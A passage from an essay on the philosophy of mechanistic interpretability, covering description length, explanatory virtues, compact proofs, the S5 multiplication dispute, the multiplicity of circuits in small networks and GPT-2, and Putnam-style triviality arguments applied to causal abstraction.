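Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. We can still use beliefs to predict what people will do, so Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a pattern can be explanatory even if it doesn't match any single mechanism.

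This is a reasonable defence of linguistic theory, but it doesn't help much with mechanistic explanations, which have to name internal parts. "Drop the repeated name" could be a real pattern in GPT-2 small's answers even if no part of the network carried out that step. To support a claim about the mechanism, the pattern must also shorten our description of the activations, or of what happens when researchers intervene on them.

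Another commentator, Millière, was more optimistic that interpretability research could show which algorithms language models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald support this research but doubt it will give clear-cut answers. Both brains and language models spread their computations, many of them approximate, over many units. A tool that is too flexible can also find structure that isn't there. Futrell and Mahowald think researchers may have to get used to "shades of gray" about which algorithms are real. This fits Dennett's test, because a pattern can shorten a description by a lot or a little.

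### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. The most general measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data x. A different programming language may give a different value, but there is a limit to the difference. According to the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

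|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because putting an interpreter for V in front of a program in V turns it into a program in U, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the data.

The constant is negligible if we are comparing descriptions that differ by billions of bits, but it can decide the result for a small network. Suppose one explanation takes 300 bits to state in U and 900 in V, while a rival takes 700 bits in U and 400 in V. Each explanation is shorter in one of the languages. The theorem allows this if c is at least 600, and interpreters for practical programming languages are far longer than that. For example, the neuron that follows a single wave is easy to describe in a language that has a command for cosines, but in other languages one has to define cosines first. (Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" raises a related problem about which words are natural.)

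A large network doesn't automatically solve this problem, because whether a ranking holds across languages depends on the gap between the explanations. The weights of GPT-2 small take up billions of bits, but two explanations of it that differ by only 500 bits could still swap ranks when we switch languages. If one rule has far fewer exceptions than another over millions of prompts, it can save more bits than any reasonable choice of language could add.

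No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes. Gauderis and colleagues divide the complexity of an explanation into two parts. One is the complexity of describing a network's components and how they are connected, which they treat as objective. The other is the complexity of relating those components to human concepts, which depends on the reader. They then look for the simplest explanation whose error stays below a limit that the user sets. But even the first part involves a choice, because the length of a description depends on the code used to write it. They recommend a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that people are likely to find interpretable, such as sparse ones. That choice may be sensible, but it builds some expectations about the reader into the part they treat as objective.

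### Which virtues are signs of truth

Scientists value other qualities in an explanation besides brevity. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such qualities from four accounts of scientific explanation and call them explanatory virtues. They claim that an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

We can test this claim on the full arithmetic trace, an explanation we already know is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that it is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but not simple, fruitful or hard to vary, the three virtues they consider most important for choosing between explanations. This doesn't refute their claim, because a true explanation can lack a good sign of truth, just as some infections don't cause a fever. But when we already know the arithmetic, we often use these virtues to choose among true explanations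 rather than to find out what is true.

Some of the virtues are clearly connected to truth. Consistency is one, because an explanation that contradicts itself can't be true. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data researchers used to develop it, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they had not yet seen. Fruitfulness is usually better evidence, because nobody can adjust an explanation to fit results they don't have. For a neural network, the unseen data can include the results of new interventions.

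Precision is less directly connected to truth. A precise explanation rules out more possibilities, so it is less likely to be true before we test it. But if it makes a risky prediction that proves correct, we gain more reason to believe it than we would for a vague explanation that fits almost any result.

Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than it predicts them separately. For two observations, the formula is

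log₂ [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose a network gets two tasks both right half the time and both wrong the other half. If we explain both tasks by the same head, we can assign a probability of 1/2 to the network getting both right. If we treat the tasks as unrelated, we assign 1/4. The first explanation has 1 bit of co-explanation and the second has none. This difference is evidence that the tasks share something, though not necessarily a head. If the network uses two separate heads that respond to the same cue, the first explanation is simpler than the actual mechanism, and a researcher could show this by ablating one head at a time.

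Simplicity is harder to assess. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, as happens with the dictionaries of SAEs. They also affect other virtues. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

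log Accuracy(E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity, so this virtue also depends on the choice of measure.

In most sciences, preferring simple theories helps keep people from fitting noise in limited data. Researchers who study a network can calculate its activations exactly, so they need a different reason to think a simpler explanation is more likely to be true. One possible reason is that training tends to produce simple mechanisms. But then the right measure of simplicity is whichever one training favours, and researchers have to discover what that is.

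### Scoring an explanation by a proof

We can also test an explanation by whether it helps us prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They write a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number that can never exceed the true accuracy. They judge the proof by its length, which is determined by the program's running time, and by how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

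We can write two such programs without explaining the network. One tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. The other immediately returns zero, which is always a valid lower bound but an uninformative one. A good explanation should allow us to write a program between these extremes, because it gives us reasons not to check every input separately.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all. They found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off:

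| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation; tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| More of the explanation of what each path does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its bound is much worse.

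The bounds get worse because the explanation isn't exact. The parts it leaves out look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the largest error this noise could cause. For example, if ten components each cause an error of at most 0.1, the errors might mostly cancel in practice, but the proof has to assume that they could add up to 1. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take many of the virtues into account, but add that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

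The bound is a theorem about the network, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. People choose which property to prove and how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof. But an explanation that leads to a shorter proof and a tighter bound than its rival scores better however we weigh length against tightness. A more serious limitation is that a proof of accuracy need not follow the steps by which the network reaches its answers. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more mechanistic understanding, but someone might still find a short proof that doesn't rely on it.

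### The dispute over group multiplication

Compact proofs have played a part in a disagreement about small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same result as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this collection the group S₅ and call combining two rearrangements multiplication. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, receives two rearrangements, and has to identify their product. There are only 14,400 possible input pairs.

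Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representation theory, which studies groups by replacing their members with matrices. They started from earlier work on networks that add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Such a network treats each number as a rotation. To add a and b, it combines their rotations and gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

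cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few values of k. Every term is highest when c is the right answer, since the cosine of zero is 1.

Their algorithm extends this idea to any finite group. The network converts the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is highest when c is ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

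Each group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, seven neurons used the "sign" representation, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another 119 used the four-dimensional "standard" representation, and the remaining two were always off. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that carried ρ(ab) for the standard representation, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that carried only ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, but the representations used varied between training runs.

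In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same type of network on the same task and reached "completely different conclusions". They noticed that most neurons sort rearrangements into classes and treat all the members of each class alike. In one example, a neuron divides the possible first inputs into five classes of 24, which contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. It divides the second inputs into five other classes, which contribute −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The two contributions add up to zero in five of the 25 combinations of classes, exactly those in which the product puts object 5 in first place.

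If this neuron is active, object 5 can't be in first place. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the opposite signs to cover those cases. There are 25 ways to pair an object with a place, and the arrangements that share a pairing form a class called a coset. Neurons for all 25 pairings would together be enough to identify the product. On this account, the network finds the answer by ruling out the alternatives, which can be explained without mentioning matrices.

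Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to motivate their list of virtues, and they describe the two proposed mechanisms as mutually inconsistent. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, had already found that the two accounts were closer than they seemed. The matrices of the standard representation act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors. Each matrix only rearranges these vectors among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron onto itself rearranges its corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. They found that the network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the set, or 25 pairs for the standard representation.

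They also proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when the weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. All 100 S₅ networks that Wu and colleagues trained met both conditions. The two observations were therefore compatible, but they were not notational variants, because weights can meet one condition without meeting the other.

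Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply two matrices. The coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs should cancel, but not how large their sum should be the rest of the time. If the sum were also close to zero for many other inputs, the network would make mistakes.

Wu and colleagues then used compact proofs to compare the coset and ρ-set explanations. If a network followed the ρ-set explanation perfectly, its margin of success would be the same for every pair of inputs, so a program would only have to check one pair and then calculate how far the real network could differ from the perfect one. These proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

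Most of the bounds on accuracy were close to either 100% or zero, so the average proven accuracy of 50.4% is misleading. The average was 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted the explanation when the researchers inspected them, and close to zero for the other 45. The proofs based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

The ρ-set explanation also accounts for why networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than the other four-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn the two equally often, because they had assumed that a representation's number of dimensions measured its complexity. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, while the other's has ten, so complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Both the number of dimensions and the size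 of the smallest ρ-set seem like natural measures of simplicity, but only the second correctly orders all the representations by how often networks learn them.

The bound of 0% does not show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues say that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may make assumptions that are too pessimistic. Another reason for caution is that they designed the proofs for both their own explanation and its rival. The earlier evidence for the coset account was not decisive either. Stander and colleagues had supported it with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated these interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe.

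The high bounds are much stronger evidence, and they don't seem to be a matter of taste. Someone who knows representation theory may find ρ-sets simple while someone else finds them baffling, but the program returns the same number for both. For these networks, facts about the weights supported a third explanation that included what was right in the first two. A person can still choose to talk about cosets or matrices when only one of them matters for the question.

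The question is still partly open for the other 45 networks. Some had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training settled on a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, as networks trained on modular addition seem to do. Yip and colleagues found in 2024 that the ReLU neurons in modular addition networks carry out a form of numerical integration, which approximates a continuous sum with a limited number of samples. If Wu and colleagues are right, there may be no single answer to how networks multiply in S₅, even if there is a right answer for each network.

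Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a 2025 project that aims to make compact proofs work on larger networks by fine-tuning the networks to match their interpretations. This could help someone who wants guarantees about a system before deploying it. But a tight bound would then be evidence about the fine-tuned network, which fits the explanation partly because researchers chose the explanation first and then changed the weights to match it.

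## How many explanations fit one network

In the dispute over S₅ networks, researchers compared the two or three explanations they had thought of. If a network is small enough, they can test every explanation of a given type. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) did this and found that a network with six hidden neurons can have tens of thousands of explanations that pass the field's usual tests. This is a serious problem for realists if the explanations compete, but many don't.

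### Testing every candidate

Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1, and otherwise 0. An explanation of it consists of an algorithm made of logical steps and a claim about which neurons carry out each step. One such algorithm is

(A or B) and not (A and B)

Interpretability researchers usually search for explanations in one of two ways. Some find a circuit and then interpret it. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues went through the possible circuits, deleted everything outside each one, and called the circuit perfect if it still gave the right answer every time. They then went through each perfect circuit layer by layer and listed every logical operation that fitted its neurons' activations. For example, a neuron whose activation is high whenever at least one input is 1 fits "A or B".

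Other researchers propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's intermediate steps with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They counted only "minimal" mappings, which leaves out narrower versions of the same mapping.

A search of one XOR network found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. A test of just two algorithms on the same network found that both fitted, with a combined 159 perfect minimal mappings.

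Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions. As the size of each hidden layer increased from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

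Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations for each, probably because they had less spare capacity. The decline stopped being statistically significant after four functions. Training to a lower error made little difference to the number of explanations. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a logical function had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. The full network must have at least as many, because joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network. But these circuits differ only in the last few layers, so we learn little from them about how the network processes an image.

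### Which explanations really compete

It is easy to find a large number of explanations for one network. Suppose we can remove any combination of ten connections from a network without changing its answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which of the ten to include in a circuit, and each counts as a separate perfect circuit, although the mechanism is the same in all of them.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This is much broader than the usual meaning of incompatible, which is that two claims can't both be true. Two circuits, for example, can each be enough to compute XOR. To find out whether two explanations compete, we have to ask whether both could be true and, if not, whether any experiment could decide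 between them.

We can do this for another XOR network, whose explanations Méloux and colleagues list in an appendix. They tried 56 formulas for XOR. Only four fitted, in a total of 12 mappings. Call the three neurons in the first hidden layer n₀, n₁ and n₂. According to one mapping, n₂ carries "A or B" and n₁ carries "not (A and B)", and the network combines them as

(A or B) and not (A and B)

According to another, n₂ carries "not (A or B)" and n₁ carries "A and B", and the network combines them as

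not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

These two mappings are notational variants, because both refer to the same two neurons and the second only reverses which activations count as 1. Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude trivial variations such as negated steps, but their list still includes this pair. Counting each such pair once reduces the 12 mappings to six.

Other mappings each describe only part of a redundant arrangement. In one, n₂ carries "A or B", and in another, n₀ does. Both can be true, but each omits a neuron that affects the output. The perfect score for n₀ means that changing n₀ can change the output, which the mapping that includes only n₂ doesn't predict.

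It may seem odd that two neurons can each get a perfect score for the same job. A simple system shows how this can happen. Let x and y both be 1 if A or B is 1, let z be the sum A + B, and let the output be 1 if

x + y − z ≥ 1

This computes XOR. On the input (0, 0), changing either x or y alone to 1 turns the output on. On (0, 1), changing either alone to 0 turns the output off. A researcher who tests only x will find that x behaves exactly like the "A or B" step, and one who tests only y will find the same about y. IIA tests only the neurons an explanation mentions, so a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

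All 12 mappings rely on the same facts about five neurons. One neuron carries "A and B", two carry "A or B", and two in the second layer carry XOR. The mappings use different neurons from this list, and the longer formulas also connect them differently.

Some explanations do conflict. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network. In the first two, a second-layer neuron p is 1 when the inputs are equal, and another, q, is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The two interpretations differ only in the last step, where the output is "not p" in one and "q and not p" in the other.

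| Inputs | p | q | "not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input produces this | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both interpretations are right for every input, but they make different predictions for the last row. We can produce that case by running the circuit on (0, 1) and swapping in the value that q has on (1, 1). Whatever the output is, at least one interpretation must be wrong. The tests that Méloux and colleagues used therefore did not determine which interpretation to choose, but there is still a fact about which is better.

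Méloux and colleagues compare their results to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics make the same predictions while seeming to posit different things. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v, the two forms start from

L = ½mv² − ½kx²
H = p²/2m + ½kx², where p = mv

The Lagrangian uses velocity and the Hamiltonian uses momentum, but both lead to the same equation of motion, ma = −kx. A standard transformation converts one into the other, so many people regard them as notational variants, although some philosophers think they describe different structures in the world. Either way, no experiment could favour one over the other. The comparison therefore fits the two formulas that differ only by negation, but not the two claims about p and q, because a single swap would distinguish them.

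### One gate, two functions

Some choices of labels remain open even after every experiment has been done. For example, an electronic gate might give a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. It computes AND if high voltage means 1, and OR if high voltage means 0.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
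| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define it as a situation where one physical system potentially computes several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which one it actually computes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and concludes from the gate that what any system computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

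For the gate, this looks like relabelling. Someone who calls it an AND gate and someone who calls it an OR gate agree about every voltage, and each can translate the other's description. Even if we choose separately what high voltage means for each input and for the output, we can describe the gate as only eight of the 16 logical functions of two inputs. XOR is not one of the eight, because it gives 1 for two of the four input combinations and 0 for the other two. However we label the voltages, our gate treats one combination differently from the other three.

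Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this from indeterminacy about how to group physical states. The neuron q is an example. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when they differ. In some of the interpretations, an activation above 0.777 counts as 1, so q carries "not (A and B)". In others, the threshold is 0.987, so q carries XOR. We can't turn one interpretation into the other by swapping 0 and 1. But researchers can test whether the middle level affects the output like the highest level or like the lowest. If its effects differ from both, both two-way groupings are too coarse.

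The rest of the system might settle which function a gate computes. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, imagines the same gate in two machines that move an arm. In the first, the arm moves if either of two sensors is stimulated, so we would call the gate OR. In the second, the arm moves only if both are stimulated, so we would call it AND. Our gate could do both jobs if low voltage stood for stimulation and movement in the first machine, and high voltage did in the second. Shagrir thinks the two interpretations explain why the arms move differently. Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate has the same causal organisation in both machines, and that the difference lies in how it responds to different input voltages.

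Egan's reply seems right about the movement, because once we know the voltages and the wiring, calling the gate AND or OR doesn't help explain it. But the wiring gives us a good reason to choose one label for each machine. A defender of indeterminacy can accept this and still say that the gate by itself has no single function. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* appeals instead to what a system is for.

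The wider context determines less inside a neural network than at its input and output. The training data determine what 0 and 1 mean at the input and output, so the network computes XOR and not its negation. Nothing similar determines whether high activation in n₁ means "A and B" or "not (A and B)", since we can reverse the label and adjust our description of the next step to match. When Méloux and colleagues interpreted circuits, they avoided double counting by assigning 1 to the higher activations "by convention". That choice is a convention in the strict sense, though a very minor one, because it doesn't affect any prediction.

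### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues accept that a few neurons trained on XOR are very different from a language model, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 on the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". They searched for circuits that work with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits ranked the right name higher every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two.

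This overlap is about twice what one would expect by chance, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Their figures imply that the network has about 32,500 connections, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. When they repeated the search 20 times, the circuits varied widely but seemed to share a small core. All 20 had 11 connections in common, whereas random selections of that size would almost certainly have none. A circuit of only those 11 connections gave the right name over 90% of the time.

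Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. They reduced it to three connections that were 86.7% accurate without the rest of the network. When they removed any one of the three from the full network, accuracy stayed above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. A new search without the three connections found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. But when they separated the sentences by whether the repeated name came first or second, they found accurate circuits for each type that used none of the three.

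These last circuits may be solving an easier problem. If the repeated name always comes first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a circuit can succeed by always choosing the second name, without detecting the repetition. This shortcut would be right only half the time on a balanced mixture of sentences, which could explain why the search failed on the whole task. The result shows that narrower questions have different answers, but not that the original task can be done without the core.

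*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides more evidence that a "task" can combine several questions. It compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks across three models and found that the circuit for one variant often failed on the other. All three models had pairs of variants of the name task where neither variant's circuit worked on the other's sentences.

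Another objection is that researchers find too many circuits because their requirements are too weak, such as only having to choose the right one of two names. Chen and colleagues also tried a different search method under two requirements. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the lowest overlap between any two runs was 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second requirement keeps connections unrelated to the task. Even so, the stricter requirement made the results agree more, as richer interventions did in the example of two redundant pathways.

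Disagreement between circuits may also come from noise in the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, like a survey result, and test how much it changes with a new sample. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. When they repeatedly resampled the example prompts, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.799.

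The search settings mattered more. On a task where the model has to give a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better by that measure. But on the name task, all seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences among them are not evidence that several good explanations exist.

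Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability doesn't prove a unique circuit is impossible to find, because some of the instability may come from small samples and approximations. But not all of the variation is an artefact. When they measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, a typical connection's effect still varied across prompts by about half its average size. If the network relies on different connections for different sentences, a single circuit for the whole task is an average that may not accurately describe how the network processes any one sentence.

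The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole layers of neurons were highly consistent but not specific to a task. Removing one task's circuit harmed performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent. A circuit may therefore be consistent because it is made of parts that the model needs for almost everything, which would weaken the support that consistency seems to give realists.

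*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applies the exhaustive approach to pretrained language models by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero gave completely different results about which neurons mattered than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

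*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models can use several algorithms together for one task, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. An explanation that mentions only one of these algorithms or copies is incomplete. A realist about mechanisms can accept this, because realism doesn't require each behaviour to have only one mechanism.

### When two explanations are the same

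To count explanations, we need to know when two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This criterion classifies the XOR examples well. Any network that computes "(A or B) and not (A and B)" also fits the negated version once we reverse the labels. But a network could compute "not p" without computing "q and not p", so those two interpretations are different.

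Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation that doesn't require knowing either algorithm. They take two models and create variants of each by changing components that seem irrelevant to the task. They then measure how similar the models' internal activations are, allowing for linear transformations such as rotations. The score is close to 1 if each model is as likely to resemble the other model as to resemble one of its own variants, and 0 if each model always resembles its own variants more.

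The first test used transformers with known algorithms. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two detected duplicates by counting, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks that used the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting.

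Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the name task. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. The score averaged 0.13 between models from different families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. If this result holds up, people may be able to learn about a large model by studying a smaller one that works in the same way.

The method has two limits as a test of whether explanations are objectively the same. It relies on an earlier circuit analysis to identify the irrelevant components, so an unstable circuit could affect the score. Equivalence also depends on how abstractly one describes the algorithm. "Sort the list in ascending order and check it" and "sort the list in descending order and check it" are different procedures at one level and the same procedure at a more general one. Sun and Toneva accept this, and argue that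 trying to define equivalence without choosing a level leads to pathological results. People have to choose the level, but once they have, the answer depends on how the two networks work.

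## Whether any algorithm can be mapped onto any network

The searches that found thousands of explanations for one small network still restricted how neurons could correspond to an algorithm's steps. If we could match a network's internal states with an algorithm's states in any way we liked, every algorithm might fit. Philosophers faced a similar worry in the 1980s and 1990s, when they asked what makes it true that a physical object is running a program.

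### Rocks and walls that run programs

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. His argument has three main premises:

1. An object implements an automaton over some period if we can match its physical states with the automaton's states so that it goes through them in the right order.
2. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice in that period, because its surroundings keep affecting it.
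3. Any collection of physical states can count as one state of the automaton.

Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B, and the rock goes through physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A and B. For an automaton that goes through A, A, B and B, we would define A as "s₁ or s₂" instead.

The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its molecules' movements must match the program's structure. He concluded that whether something computes depends on an observer. If he was right, no fact about GPT-2 small could make "it drops the repeated name" a better account of what it computes than any other.

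Chalmers replied in 1996 that premise 1 sets too weak a condition for implementing a program. A program also determines what would have happened from other states or with other inputs, but Putnam's definitions cover only the four states that occurred. If someone had warmed the rock slightly at the start, its state would have been neither A nor B. To implement a program, an object must therefore also make the right transitions in cases that never arise.

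Chalmers saw that this requirement wasn't enough, because a rock that contained a reliable clock and a dial with many settings would still implement every automaton that takes no inputs. For automata with inputs, a record of all the inputs so far can play a similar role. He therefore added a structural requirement. Each state of the program is a list of values, and the object must divide into parts that correspond to the items on the list and affect one another as those items do. A rock almost certainly has no parts that affect one another as the variables in WordStar do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe this added requirement as a compelling response to the triviality arguments.

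Two parts of Putnam's argument remain. The first is the challenge to say which ways of dividing a system into parts and grouping its states are allowed. The second is his narrower claim that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. If that were true, saying that a network runs algorithm A would mean only that it gives the same answers as A.

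### A theorem about neural networks

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved something close to the narrower claim for neural networks, even under causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the network to match interventions on the algorithm. Since many researchers think networks spread information across neurons, the theorem allows an alignment map φ to re-describe each layer's activations h as an equally long list of new variables, φ(h). The map must be one-to-one, so it loses no information. To intervene, we calculate φ(h), replace one of the new variables with its value from another input, and use φ in reverse to turn the result back into activations.

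Take any algorithm A and any network N that meet the theorem's conditions. Then there is a map φ such that, for every input x and every swap I,

N's answer to x after I = A's answer to x after I′

where I′ is the matching swap in the algorithm. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs could be put in a numbered list, as all texts and digital images could.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states (sets of activations) in every layer.
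- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm a separate place in the right order, with at least one place to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last condition limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the same task as the network, so a network that adds numbers does not count as implementing the word processor WordStar.

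The network that adds three digits a, b and c illustrates why the theorem holds. We can choose φ so that two of the new variables, u and w, each contain a number that identifies the whole input. The input (1, 2, 3) then gives u = w = 123, and (4, 6, 1) gives u = w = 461. This is possible because different inputs have different hidden states and there are more real numbers than inputs.

Suppose someone claims that u holds P = a + b and that the network then adds c. If we run (1, 2, 3) and swap in the value of u from (4, 6, 1), we get u = 461 and w = 123. No ordinary input produces two different serial numbers, so we are still free to choose which activations this pair stands for. The algorithm requires the answer 10 + 3 = 13, so we choose a hidden state from which the network outputs 13. If we do the same for every mixed pair, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

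A rival might claim that u holds Q = b + c, and that the network then adds a. The same swap should now give 7 + 1 = 8, so the rival pairs 461 and 123 with a hidden state that leads to 8, and also gets an IIA of 100%. The two algorithms predict different results for the swap, and both succeed because each map treats different activations as the result. In each case φ, rather than the network, combines P with c or Q with a.

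Chalmers's requirement of the right counterfactual transitions doesn't prevent this, because the match holds for every possible swap. His requirement of separate parts doesn't prevent it either, if we may choose the parts after re-describing the network. The condition that different inputs have different hidden states plays the same role as his record of inputs. Without some limit on φ, saying that a network implements an algorithm adds very little to saying that it solves the task.

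The proof assumes that activations have unlimited precision. On a real computer, a 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, too few to give every text a different serial number. The theorem therefore describes an idealised network, and it does not establish whether researchers would come across such maps in practice.

### Training the map

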